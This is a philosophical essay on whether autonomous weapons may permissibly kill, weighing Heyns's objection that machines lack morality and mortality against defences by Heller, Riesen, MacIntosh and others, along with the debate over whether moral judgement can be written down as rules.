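# May good robots kill bad people? Moral worth, moral judgement and autonomous weapons

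## Where the dispute comes from and what its words mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, soldiers, philosophers and diplomats have argued for well over a decade about whether anyone may use such weapons against people. Much of the argument is about how often the machines would hit the wrong person and whether soldiers do any better. But some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, and their objection belongs to moral philosophy. It concerns what a killer must be like for a killing to be permissible, and how much permissibility depends instead on the person killed.

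In 2013 Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote in a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have "life and death powers over humans". He had just supposed, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war (international humanitarian law, the rules on whom and what fighters may attack, and how) and that they would save lives on average. Even then, he thought, one has to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when, including when the targets are enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it is, no degree of technical competence makes up for it.

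Quillette published a reply, *In Defence of Combat Robots*, in 2018, a week before diplomats were due to discuss these weapons in Geneva. The essayist was most likely Sean Welsh, a programmer and regular contributor to the magazine who wrote a doctoral thesis on how to get robots to make moral decisions. Welsh and Booth (2025) discuss this background in *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh*. The essay divides the case against autonomous weapons into four groups: doubts about compliance with the laws of war, political claims about arms races and reckless leaders, "intuitive arguments", and arguments from risks such as hacking. It places Heyns's sentence among the "intuitive arguments", with the claim that death by algorithm is an indignity and the complaint that machines have nothing at stake. The essayist then says the intuition changes if we imagine a friendly robot facing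 an enemy human who is attacking a friendly human, and asks, "What, after all, is wrong with good robots killing bad people?"

The reply to Heyns is no better grounded than his own argument, which is labelled "intuitive". The counter-question contains no premise that would make the killing permissible. It describes a scene that many readers don't object to, and the essayist supports it with American polling on how opinion shifts with context. Heyns was open about relying on people's reactions. He granted that "killer robots" is an emotive phrase but held that nobody could ignore the strength of the feeling behind it, and he cited the comparison of these weapons to a mechanized pesticide, with human beings as the vermin.

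Each author also had the beginnings of an argument for their intuition, which the label hides. Heyns believed that some human being has to make the decision to kill and so take responsibility for each life lost. The essayist thinks a human being does make that decision, when installing the machine's rules.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns later separated two questions that people on both sides tend to mix: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The "can" question is whether machine targeting complies with the laws of war at least as well as human targeting does. Heyns chose human performance as the standard, rather than perfection, because soldiers make mistakes in a disconcerting number of cases. The "should" question is whether machines ought to hold this power even if they meet that standard, and by then Heyns had concluded that fully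 autonomous ones ought not. The position is still current. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described life-and-death decisions by algorithm as "not something that you can fix with better technology". Much of the 2018 essay, including its material on vision systems and human error, addresses the "can" question, and the line about good robots and bad people is its shortest answer to the "should" question.

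### The basic terms

Both sides mean the same machines. Heyns used a definition endorsed by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, and the essayist quotes the Pentagon's version of it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, fires at any moving object within its area. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person picks its target. Some air-defence systems, such as the American Patriot, qualify when they run in automatic mode, but few people are troubled by their use against missiles. The moral dispute is about the weapons that select human beings as targets.

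Governments have been working with a description of autonomous weapons in which the designer's intent doesn't matter. In September 2026 the chair of the UN's expert group on these weapons told delegates that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function, according to a UN transcript.

A weapon can be "autonomous" in this sense without having free will. Even a simple machine could be an autonomous weapon if it had a gun and a good enough camera. It would not be a *moral agent*, a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A soldier who refuses an order to shoot prisoners because shooting them would be murder is a moral agent. Heyns wrote flatly that robots have no moral agency, and the essayist comes close to agreeing, arguing that there is no point in punishing a robot that feels nothing and follows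 rules mechanically.

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that harming it can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but a drone has no moral status, so kicking one wrongs at most its owner. A being can have moral status without being a moral agent, as a newborn baby does. When Heyns wrote that machines lack morality, he was denying that they are moral agents.

Two rules from the laws of war come up constantly. *Distinction* allows fighters to aim attacks at combatants and military objects but forbids aiming them at civilians. Heyns gives the hard case of a weapon that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. *Proportionality* requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An enemy tank is a lawful target, but a commander may have to hold fire if it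 is parked beside a full kindergarten.

The essayist treats most of proportionality as a look-up table that matches weapons to targets, such as an anti-tank missile to a tank and a bullet to an infantryman. That seems to be a mistake, because proportionality is about how much civilian harm is acceptable in an attack, not which weapon would work. As Heyns noted, the acceptable amount changes with the target's value at that moment in the conflict. The essayist concedes that the kindergarten case is more complex, though not impossible to solve.

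### What the slogan runs together

The counter-question about good robots gets much of its force from ambiguous words. The essay refers to a "friendly robot" and an "enemy human" in one sentence, then to "good robots" and "bad people" in the next, without showing that friendly robots are good or that enemies are bad.

A "good robot" may simply be one on our side. The essay's example is K2SO, the droid in the Star Wars film *Rogue One* that kills about a dozen Imperial Stormtroopers for the rebels. K2SO was an Imperial droid until somebody reprogrammed it. If the reprogramming made it good, then "good" means "ours", and the Empire could equally call its own droids good.

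A robot might also count as good because it follows the rules, meaning that it never fires on a civilian or does so less often than soldiers do. Defenders probably need this sense of "good". It also fits the approach to aligning AI with human values that Welsh described to Zoe Booth in 2025, which was to set abstract values aside and have the machine comply with the law of the country it is in.

In the most demanding sense, a good robot would be virtuous. It would hold its fire because it cared about the people in front of it. The essayist cannot mean this, because the essay describes the machine as executing its rules without doubt, conscience or guilt. Whether anyone could build a robot that is good in more than the rule-keeping sense is a question for machine ethics, the study and building of machines whose behaviour is guided by moral considerations.

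"Bad people" is even harder to define. It may mean the enemy, in which case who is bad depends on which side one is on. It may mean lawful targets, but in that case a conscript asleep in his barracks who has never fired a shot counts as bad. It may also mean people who are *liable to be killed*, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be killed in a given situation, so killing them does not wrong them. The standard example is a gunman about to fire into a crowd, though philosophers disagree about what makes him liable and how many soldiers are liable too. Finally, "bad" may just mean wicked. A retired torturer is wicked, but he is not a combatant and threatens nobody, so a robot that shot him would be executing him without trial.

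The essay gives salafi-jihadis attacking friendly troops as its example of people whom voters would let a robot kill. They are the enemy, they are lawful targets, most people would think them liable, and most would call them wicked. Nobody has to say which of these four properties makes killing them acceptable, but one does have to say in the case of the conscript.

Some writers use "moral worth" to mean moral status, and others use it loosely to mean good character. In moral philosophy, the *moral worth of an action* is, more narrowly, the credit the action earns when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose two soldiers don't shoot at a figure in a doorway, one because she sees that it is a child and the other because his rifle jams. The child lives either way, but only the first soldier's restraint has moral worth. A machine that holds its fire because a rule excludes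 small figures falls somewhere between these cases, and much of the dispute is about which soldier it resembles.

These senses also matter for the people targeted, because someone who is liable to be killed still has moral status. The gunman may be shot if nothing milder will stop him, but nobody may torture him or go on shooting once he has dropped the gun. The comparison with vermin was meant to warn against the easy slide from "bad people" to "people who matter less".

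Three senses of "good robot" and four of "bad people" give twelve versions of the question, most of which are not worth much argument. The one worth answering is whether a weapon that reliably follows the rules of war may kill people who are both lawful targets and morally liable to be killed.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Neither author wrote out premises, so this is a rough step-by-step reconstruction of the critics' argument, with the question each step raises.

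1. Only a moral agent may decide that a person is to die. Why should that be so, if a soldier could permissibly have fired the same shot? The critic has to show that even a faultless machine wrongs the people it kills.
2. A machine is not a moral agent. What does moral judgement take, and could a machine have it or do without it?
3. Only a being with a life of its own to lose may decide that a person is to die, and a machine has none. What does mortality contribute to such a decision?
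4. Anyone who uses an autonomous weapon hands this decision to the machine. Or do the humans who built and launched it do the killing, with the machine as their tool?
5. So nobody may use an autonomous weapon against people, however well it performs.

Heyns's phrase "morality and mortality" leaves open whether lacking only one of them would be enough to disqualify a decision-maker from deciding who dies. A wolf is mortal but has no morality, and hardly anyone would let it decide. The case of an angel, which would have morality but not mortality, is less obvious. This suggests that the appeal to morality matters more than the appeal to mortality.

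The defenders' reply needs premises of its own.

1. Some people are liable to be killed. Who are they, and are they the same people whom the laws of war allow soldiers to attack?
2. A machine can pick them out, and spare everyone else, at least as reliably as soldiers can. Can it, when liability depends on conduct and intentions that no sensor registers directly?
3. If killing someone is permissible, it makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine selects the target, and the weapon that makes fewer mistakes is the better one. How strong is this case once its defenders spell it out?
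4. The feeling that it does make a difference fades when the robot is protecting one's own side, so that feeling cannot carry the critics' argument. How much do such feelings prove, for either side?
5. Engineers can build a machine that is good in the sense required. What have they built so far, and would a good machine obey a bad order?
6. So good robots may kill bad people.

The two arguments contradict each other only on whether it matters in itself that a person rather than a machine selects the target. Heyns was willing to accept that the machines are accurate and still object to them. Citing better accuracy figures therefore does not answer his objection, although greater accuracy may matter a great deal to nearby civilians.

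### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, agreed to start developing international rules on these weapons. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Whether the rules will be binding is still undecided. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous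 weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

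## The case for letting good robots kill bad people

Defenders of autonomous weapons begin with rights. Suppose a gunman is firing on a column of refugees and a sniper may permissibly shoot him. The gunman is liable to be killed, so the sniper's shot does not wrong him. Now suppose an autonomous weapon replaces the sniper and fires at the same man at the same moment, with less chance of hitting a refugee. If using it is wrong, it ought to wrong somebody. It can't be the refugees, who are safer, or the sniper, who is back at base. That leaves the gunman, but he lost his right not to be killed when he shot at the refugees, regardless of whether a person or a machine shoots him.

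A critic can reply that the gunman kept a different right, the right to have a human being decide whether to kill him. The critic then has to explain where this right comes from and why the gunman kept it when he lost the right not to be killed, which most people would think is more important.

In a more popular version of the argument, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh imagines a choice between a morally bad human who would kill an undeserving person and a morally good robot that would kill only a deserving one. He thinks most people would pick the robot. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, quotes this with approval in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which is probably the fullest defence of these weapons. But MacIntosh's choice is lopsided. If the options were a decent soldier and a faulty robot, most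 people would pick the soldier.

The concessions Heller collects from critics are better evidence of the argument's strength. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who considers autonomous weapons evil in themselves, accepts that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants than soldiers do. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but say that reducing expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override this objection. Even Heyns wrote in 2013 that there could be an obligation to use machines that complied with the laws of war better than humans do. Heller thinks the law already contains that obligation, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians.

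### A village, a patrol and a machine

A hypothetical case shows what the argument depends on. Ten militia fighters hold part of a village where 200 civilians live. All ten are lawful targets and morally liable to be killed. A commander on the just side of the war has to dislodge them. A patrol would probably kill the ten fighters and four civilians, and lose two soldiers. An autonomous weapon would probably kill the ten fighters and one civilian, without putting any soldiers at risk.

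Each villager faces a 2% chance of death if the commander sends the patrol and a 0.5% chance if the commander sends the machine. The villager the machine kills might have survived the patrol, and her family has a real grievance. But before the attack, when nobody knew who would die, all 200 villagers had reason to hope the commander would send the machine.

If the fighters were not liable, perhaps because the militia forced them to enlist, both attacks would wrong them, so their innocence would give the commander no reason to prefer the patrol. If they were liable but the machine would kill eight villagers instead of one, the case for using it would fail, even though it would still spare two soldiers.

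Critics attack the assumption that it makes no difference in itself whether a person or a machine selects the target. Suppose they are right, and selection by a machine is a *pro tanto reason* against the attack, meaning a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. The ten fighters then suffer an extra wrong, but it would have to be a grave one to outweigh the lives of three villagers and two soldiers, given that the fighters die either way. Defenders can therefore accept that it matters who or what selects the target, as long as it matters less than the lives at stake. If the machine and the patrol would kill equally many villagers, and the patrol were in no danger, even a weak pro tanto reason would be enough to make the patrol the better choice.

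The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about accuracy, unless the critic's objection is absolute. Alex Leveringhaus, for example, says that one could imagine a technically perfect machine that fully obeyed the laws of war and still oppose it. Heller admits that he can't rebut this position, since people either accept its premises or don't. But anyone who holds it should acknowledge that they are accepting the deaths of three more villagers in order to have a person select the targets.

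### Risk to one's own side

The two soldiers matter as well. In *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted drones, Strawser argued for the *principle of unnecessary risk*, roughly that a state should not expose its own soldiers to lethal risk without good reason. Guns, tanks and drones all move soldiers further from harm. Strawser concludes that a military taking just action has a duty to use drones in place of crewed aircraft if it can do so without losing much capability. The duty covers only just actions, so an aggressor cannot appeal to it.

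Strawser declined to take the step from drones to autonomous weapons, though it seems a short one. He thought the principle strong but not absolute, and he found the principled objections to autonomous weapons weighty enough to override it. It is also doubtful that taking the drone operator out of the decision would save more than a few lives, if any, because someone who flies a drone from a bunker in Nevada is already about as safe as a person at war can be.

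Erich Riesen, a philosopher who trained in psychology, takes up both points in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He thinks Strawser skewed the argument by counting only lethal risk. Soldiers also suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt, as do drone pilots working from Nevada. Riesen's extended principle is that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk, where "moral risk" means the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful death.

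This argument requires less of autonomous weapons than most do, since they need only match the average performance of systems that people operate, such as drones, rather than beat human performance. Riesen concludes only that governments should keep developing these weapons and should not ban them now. He leaves open whether using them would be right once all objections are considered.

Riesen supports his unusual claim about moral risk with a thought experiment. The American military is considering a drone strike on a house that holds three high-level terrorists and three civilians. The decision could be made by one commander alone or by secret vote of a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders. Both are equally likely to decide correctly, and in this case both would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame. He compares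 blame with pain, whose badness he thinks grows faster than its intensity, so that 100 units of pain in one person is worse than one unit in each of a hundred people. If badness grew with the square of the intensity, for instance, the total badness would be 10,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. Drawing on Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, Riesen argues that when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills a civilian, the blame is likewise spread among designers, testers, officials and commanders instead of falling on one young soldier.

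The comparison with pain is shaky. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever its cause, but blame is a response to something the person did, and it isn't obvious that a wrongful killing becomes less bad when more people share in it. Spreading blame can also make people careless. Riesen grants that this might happen with drone pilots but replies that it cannot change how an autonomous weapon behaves. But that behaviour depends on engineers and testers, who can become careless too.

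The psychological half of the extension is stronger. Ognjen Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, makes the same point by appealing to compassion. If a machine and a soldier would carry out the same killing, he thinks it is morally better to use the machine than to put a being capable of remorse through something known to traumatize people. He notes that countries with capital punishment already try to distance the executioner from the death. Susanne Burri, whom he quotes, draws a similar conclusion from necessity, the condition that harm is permitted only if no less harmful means would achieve the legitimate aim. She applies this condition to harm on one's own side, so replacing soldiers with machines is a way to pursue a just goal with less harm to them.

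Riesen also argues that using robots could spare enemy lives. A robot has no moral status, so losing one costs only money. Its commander can let it wait, demand more certainty before it fires, or send it in with non-lethal weapons where soldiers would have to shoot first. Riesen mentions the engineer John Canning's hope for a "dream-machine" that would target weapons instead of the people holding them. As Riesen says, remotely piloted machines share this advantage equally, so on its own it is no argument for autonomy. It also complicates the slogan about good robots, because a good robot might be allowed to kill fewer bad people than a good soldier would. If the machine in the village could disarm the ten fighters at no risk to anybody, necessity would forbid it to kill them, even though a patrol in mortal danger could permissibly have shot them.

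### Soldiers as the weak point

Heller's argument that machines would be more accurate is mostly about people. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and Heller regards them as the main obstacle to following the laws of war.

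He cites a study of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets in which 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who were either holding a gun or trying to surrender. When the officers were highly anxious, their share of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20%. New York police officers who returned fire in gunfights between 1998 and 2006 hit their target only 18% of the time.

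An autonomous weapon would not correct all of these different failings. The cadets were too obedient, but a machine would also fire on unidentified people unless somebody had programmed it not to. The New York officers missed, which is a reason to give them guns that aim better, but a person could still choose the target. The experiment with anxious officers comes closest to supporting the defenders' case, because fear made trained people misjudge whom to shoot, and a machine has no fear.

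Heller also cites research on mental fatigue. In the original study, *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 American infantrymen went to a live-fire range where silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds at a time. They were supposed to fire only if white lines on the target formed a T, which happened four times out of five. Each man did this once after 49 minutes of a monotonous computer task and once after 49 minutes of a documentary about trains. After the documentary, the soldiers wrongly fired at 32% of the targets they should have spared. After the computer task, their aim was no worse, but they wrongly fired at 48%.

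Heller reports this as two findings. He writes that one study found soldiers 16% more likely to shoot wrongly after 49 minutes of demanding mental work, and that later researchers put the figure at 33%, more than double. But the gap between 32 and 48 is 16 percentage points, and Head and colleagues describe the same gap as a 33% increase, apparently by dividing 16 by 48. Heller seems to have counted one experiment twice. The effect is still real and large. It is less clear what it shows about war, because telling a T from a tilted line is much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer, and soldiers who are meant to shoot nearly every target get into the habit of shooting.

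Heller doubts that better training would fix any of this. He cites reviews for the American and Canadian militaries that were pessimistic about training people out of their biases, and a shipboard simulation in which experienced officers showed the same biases as novices when judging whether aircraft were hostile. He also doesn't think it is enough to have a machine find the target and a person approve it. People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, whatever their expertise, and warnings that the system may be wrong can make them trust it too little.

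People already accept reasoning like Heller's about self-driving cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that nearly every objection to these weapons would count equally against such cars. The cars can malfunction, hackers can attack them, they must interpret ambiguous human behaviour, and it is hard to say who is responsible when they kill. Yet philosophers mostly welcome them because they hope the cars will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, whose errors cause more than 90% of accidents. Dombrovszki admits that whether either technology will save lives is an empirical question, and objects only to the double standard.

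But there is at least one good reason to treat autonomous weapons differently from self-driving cars. Other drivers want the car to understand what they are about to do, whereas an enemy wants to deceive the weapon. Dombrovszki acknowledges this but replies that everybody in a war has an interest in keeping the distinction between combatants and civilians clear. Heller's article includes a remark by the military lawyer Michael Schmitt that counts against this reply: weaker forces have been posing as civilians for decades and even centuries. A safety record from the roads would therefore be a poor guide to performance in combat.

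### Law and peace

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, offers a defence that starts from the rule of law rather than from casualty counts. The ideal of the rule of law is that people should live under principles that apply to everyone impartially. People apply principles badly because they are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. Programmers can write a machine's rules at leisure, with colleagues, overseers and interest groups checking the work, and the machine will then apply those rules under fire exactly as written. MacIntosh concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible, including the law of war.

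He also thinks law is better suited to this than it looks, because it already divides moral labour. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them, and police officers arrest people without having to master either job. Like a police officer, a machine would not need complete moral wisdom, only the ability to do one job at least as well as the fallible person who does it now.

MacIntosh's example is a civil war in which an outside power wants to arm one side but fears that it will use the weapons to take revenge on old religious enemies. He suggests that the outsider could instead send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself, which might spare lives and break the cycle of revenge. The proposal is appealing because a machine has no desire for revenge. But the machines would apply the rules of an outsider with its own interests, and if those rules are biased, every machine will apply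 the bias tirelessly. The people subject to these weapons may well feel that they are governed by a foreign programmer rather than by law.

MacIntosh concedes that his argument works best on the *rote* conception of law, in which law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally. On the *deliberation* conception, law is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case, and only its simplest parts, such as parking enforcement, are suited to automation. He adds that even on the rote view, knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. Heller can be read as siding with the rote conception for the laws of war, since he thinks most of their central rules depend on visible behaviour.

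Arandjelović makes the boldest claim, that autonomous weapons could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. He expects any major power with such weapons to face others that have them too, because the research is largely public and states spy on one another. A war between two of these powers would pit machines against machines and achieve "very little, if anything at all", so neither would have much reason to start one. If only one side has the weapons, he thinks the other would be insane to fight. He concedes that the stronger state might then occupy the weaker, which would be undesirable, but he reasons that the weaker state would have lost anyway and this way nobody dies in battle. He also thinks concern for reputation would deter many such conquests.

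Neither half of this argument is convincing. A state whose machines have destroyed the enemy's machines has achieved a great deal, because it can attack the enemy's cities unopposed. And people do fight invaders against terrible odds, partly because they would rather risk death than live under occupation. If peace means that the weak surrender on sight, counting battlefield deaths leaves out the loss of what they would have fought to defend.

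Heller, who is on the same side of the debate, thinks autonomous weapons have the opposite effect on peace. When machines replace soldiers, fewer of a state's own soldiers die in war, which makes it easier for democracies to start one. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and says critics understate it, because a war that kills fewer civilians is also easier to start. He answers that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. Riesen similarly replies that the objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer. These replies show that autonomous weapons aren't uniquely bad in this respect, but not that they will save more lives in each battle than are lost in additional wars.

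### Whether anyone can make the comparison

All these arguments except Arandjelović's argument about peace depend on machines doing at least as well as people, and in 2025 several scholars challenged Heller on that point. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the practice of comparing human accuracy with machine accuracy. Bo points out that there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting decisions and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is little to compare the machine's errors with. A machine's accuracy rate also describes only its performance on the sample of data used to measure it, and a battlefield may look nothing like that sample.

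Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced Heller's figures for machine accuracy to their sources. One figure, a system's 94.78% accuracy at recognizing objects, came from company material and referred to consumer products, including clothing. Another, nearly 95% certainty in recognizing weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. These figures are almost no evidence of how well machines would perform in combat, where smoke, camouflage and deception are normal. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith".

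That verdict is fair for those two figures, but it goes too far if it means that the belief could never have evidence behind it. The figures are also old for such a fast-changing field, so they do not show that machines would do badly either. Heller's evidence is uneven, with many experiments on stressed people but only sales material about machines.

Schwarz and Renic also worry about pace. They cite a report that approvals could reach 80 an hour in Project Maven, an American system that proposes targets for a person to approve. A weapon that kills fewer bystanders in each attack can still kill more over a war if the army attacks more often. In the village example, the machine kills one villager per attack and the patrol kills four. If machines are so quick and cheap that the army launches five attacks with them for every one it would have launched with a patrol, they kill five villagers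 where the patrol would have killed four.

Replying in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that corporate claims deserve suspicion and that nobody knows what these weapons will be able to do in ten years. But he says his argument never depended on a fixed level of accuracy. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers could there, and the state has to show that it can. He adds that the complaints about data and testing apply to soldiers too, since no army's training can cover every circumstance or expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death. He also asks what the moral argument against the machines would be if their unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than the predictable errors of people.

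Judging each situation separately does make a difference. Suppose the machine kills one villager per attack in the kind of village its makers trained it for and six in an unfamiliar kind, while the patrol kills four everywhere. If 40% of villages are unfamiliar, sending the machine to every village kills an average of three villagers per attack (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6), fewer than the patrol. Sending the machine only to familiar villages and the patrol to the others lowers the average to 2.2 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4). On Heller's test, the overall average of three would not justify using the machine in an unfamiliar village, where it kills more villagers than the patrol.

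It is hard to know in advance which kind of village one is dealing with. Bo's point about samples applies here, because an army learns that a place was unfamiliar to its machine partly by seeing the machine fail. In principle, the state should bear the burden of proof, but the government that wants the weapon also reviews its legality, so it largely judges for itself whether it has met that burden.

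Field evidence does not yet provide a clean error rate for autonomous weapons. Heller noted in 2023 that Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones could attack without human intervention, but that a person normally supervised them, so it was unclear whether anyone had used either fully autonomously. The worst recent targeting mistakes do not provide an error rate either. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, a strike there in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and what appears to have been an American strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026 that killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Crootof calls the school strike a preventable tragedy "with an AI twist".

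Heller uses both Afghan strikes as examples of human bias. In 2021 the military expected a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model, and drone operators discounted signs that the car they were watching was a different one. Autonomy probably would not have helped. An autonomous weapon with orders to destroy a car of that make and model would have hit the same car, unless somebody had also programmed it to look for evidence that the orders were mistaken.

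Heller expects autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, where bystanders are usually fewest and the target is usually a vessel or an aircraft. He expects them to do so in close fighting in dense urban areas only decades from now, if ever, because there a weapon would have to pick individual fighters out of a crowd.

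## The view that machines cannot judge because they are not moral agents

Heller and his critics disagree about how often a machine would shoot the wrong person. Someone could accept any error rate Heller proposes and still argue that a machine cannot tell good people from bad ones, because it never judges anybody. A coin-sorting machine drops each coin into the right tube without understanding what money is. An autonomous weapon would sort people in much the same way, and on this view only someone who understands what killing is should decide who may be killed.

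Two arguments lead to this conclusion, and people often treat them as one. The first is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. The second is that a machine is not the kind of thing that can make a moral judgement, whatever its program contains. Either could be right even if the other is wrong. A machine that followed a perfect set of moral rules might still not be a moral agent, and a conscious robot that worked from rules would still make mistakes if the rules had gaps.

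### Rules that run out

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) set out the argument about rules in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors and software could never remove.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is *codifiable*, meaning that someone could state it in full as rules that anyone could apply without further judgement.
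2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

To reach a conclusion about weapons, they add the premise that those who fight must be able to exercise moral judgement. This premise comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when wars and acts of war are permissible.

The second premise comes from a line of thought that John McDowell revived in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). Following Aristotle, McDowell held that the best generalizations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However carefully someone draws up a code, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. A kind person, for example, can see that a particular friend wants to be left alone today without consulting a list of kind acts. Someone without kindness could not get the same results by following rules the kind person had written down.

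Jonathan Dancy goes further. He defends *moral particularism*, the view that good moral judgement does not rest on general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. The pleasure an act would give somebody is usually a reason to do it, but a guard's pleasure in tormenting a prisoner makes the tormenting worse.

Purves and colleagues don't need Dancy to be right. They point out that philosophers who believe in principles also leave room for judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that any rule of conduct would need exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties but held that, when they conflict, we can only study the situation and form an opinion about which duty matters more. Mill and Ross share Dancy's belief that principles are not enough without judgement, which makes the second premise look very safe. But that belief leaves open whether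 a machine could supply the judgement.

A case from war shows how a rule can give the wrong result even after it is amended. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. Schieman (2024), a philosopher at the US Military Academy, notes in *LAWS and the Law* that rules of engagement in counter-insurgency wars have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seem to be giving life-saving care. Suppose a programmer lets a weapon attack any unmarked vehicle that drives up to the scene of a firefight. The weapon will then destroy the pickup of a farmer who has come to collect a wounded man. So the programmer adds an exception for vehicles that collect the wounded. But as Schieman says, fighters have often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence, and they will soon learn to load a casualty along with the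 rifles. If the programmer then withdraws the exception whenever anyone loads a weapon, a farmer who puts the wounded man's rifle in the back to keep it away from children loses his protection.

Each amendment is reasonable but leads to another mistake. An officer watching the pickup might well know what to do without being able to say which rule settled it. The law often depends on this ability. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, and Schieman observes that what this rule demands depends almost entirely on how one interprets "reasonable".

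Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the worry that strict compliance with the laws of war could put autonomous weapons at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind those laws. For instance, the laws permit soldiers to kill a conscript asleep in his barracks but don't require it, so a soldier who sees no need to kill him can spare him. A machine that attacks every lawful target within reach would break no rule, but it would kill people whom a decent soldier might have spared.

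### Replies to the argument about rules

Arandjelović argues that nobody can write morality down because people judge inconsistently and disagree with one another, which leaves no single coherent morality for rules to capture. If so, critics who object that machines lack judgement that cannot be reduced to rules are demanding more of machines than of people. He thinks their real complaint is that, with a machine, there is nobody to punish.

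This explanation doesn't fit the case of the pickup. Even if every officer in an army agreed about the farmer, the fighters and the rifle, the programmer would still have to keep amending the rule. McDowell claims that rules fail by the standards of a consistent and sensible judge, so human inconsistency can't explain the failure. Arandjelović also gives no evidence for his account of what critics secretly want.

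Arandjelović's other point is better. Burri had written that applying a moral principle to a particular situation always takes interpretation and is never purely mechanical. Arandjelović asks what interpretation could be if not mechanical, since the brain obeys the laws of physics as much as a boiling kettle does. If he is right, at least one physical mechanism, the brain, can interpret rules. This casts doubt on the first premise, that a machine would need morality to be codifiable, though it doesn't show that morality is codifiable.

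Purves and colleagues spend much less effort on that premise. They rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit know-how behind human decisions. This criticism applies much better to hand-written programs than to systems that learn from examples. Nobody has written down a complete set of rules for telling a sarcastic remark from a sincere one, yet a system trained on enough text can usually do it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor made the point more generally. He observed that people act ethically without an algorithm for ethics, and asked why engineers couldn't give a robot some equivalent of whatever procedure people use. He suggested that training a neural network might produce one.

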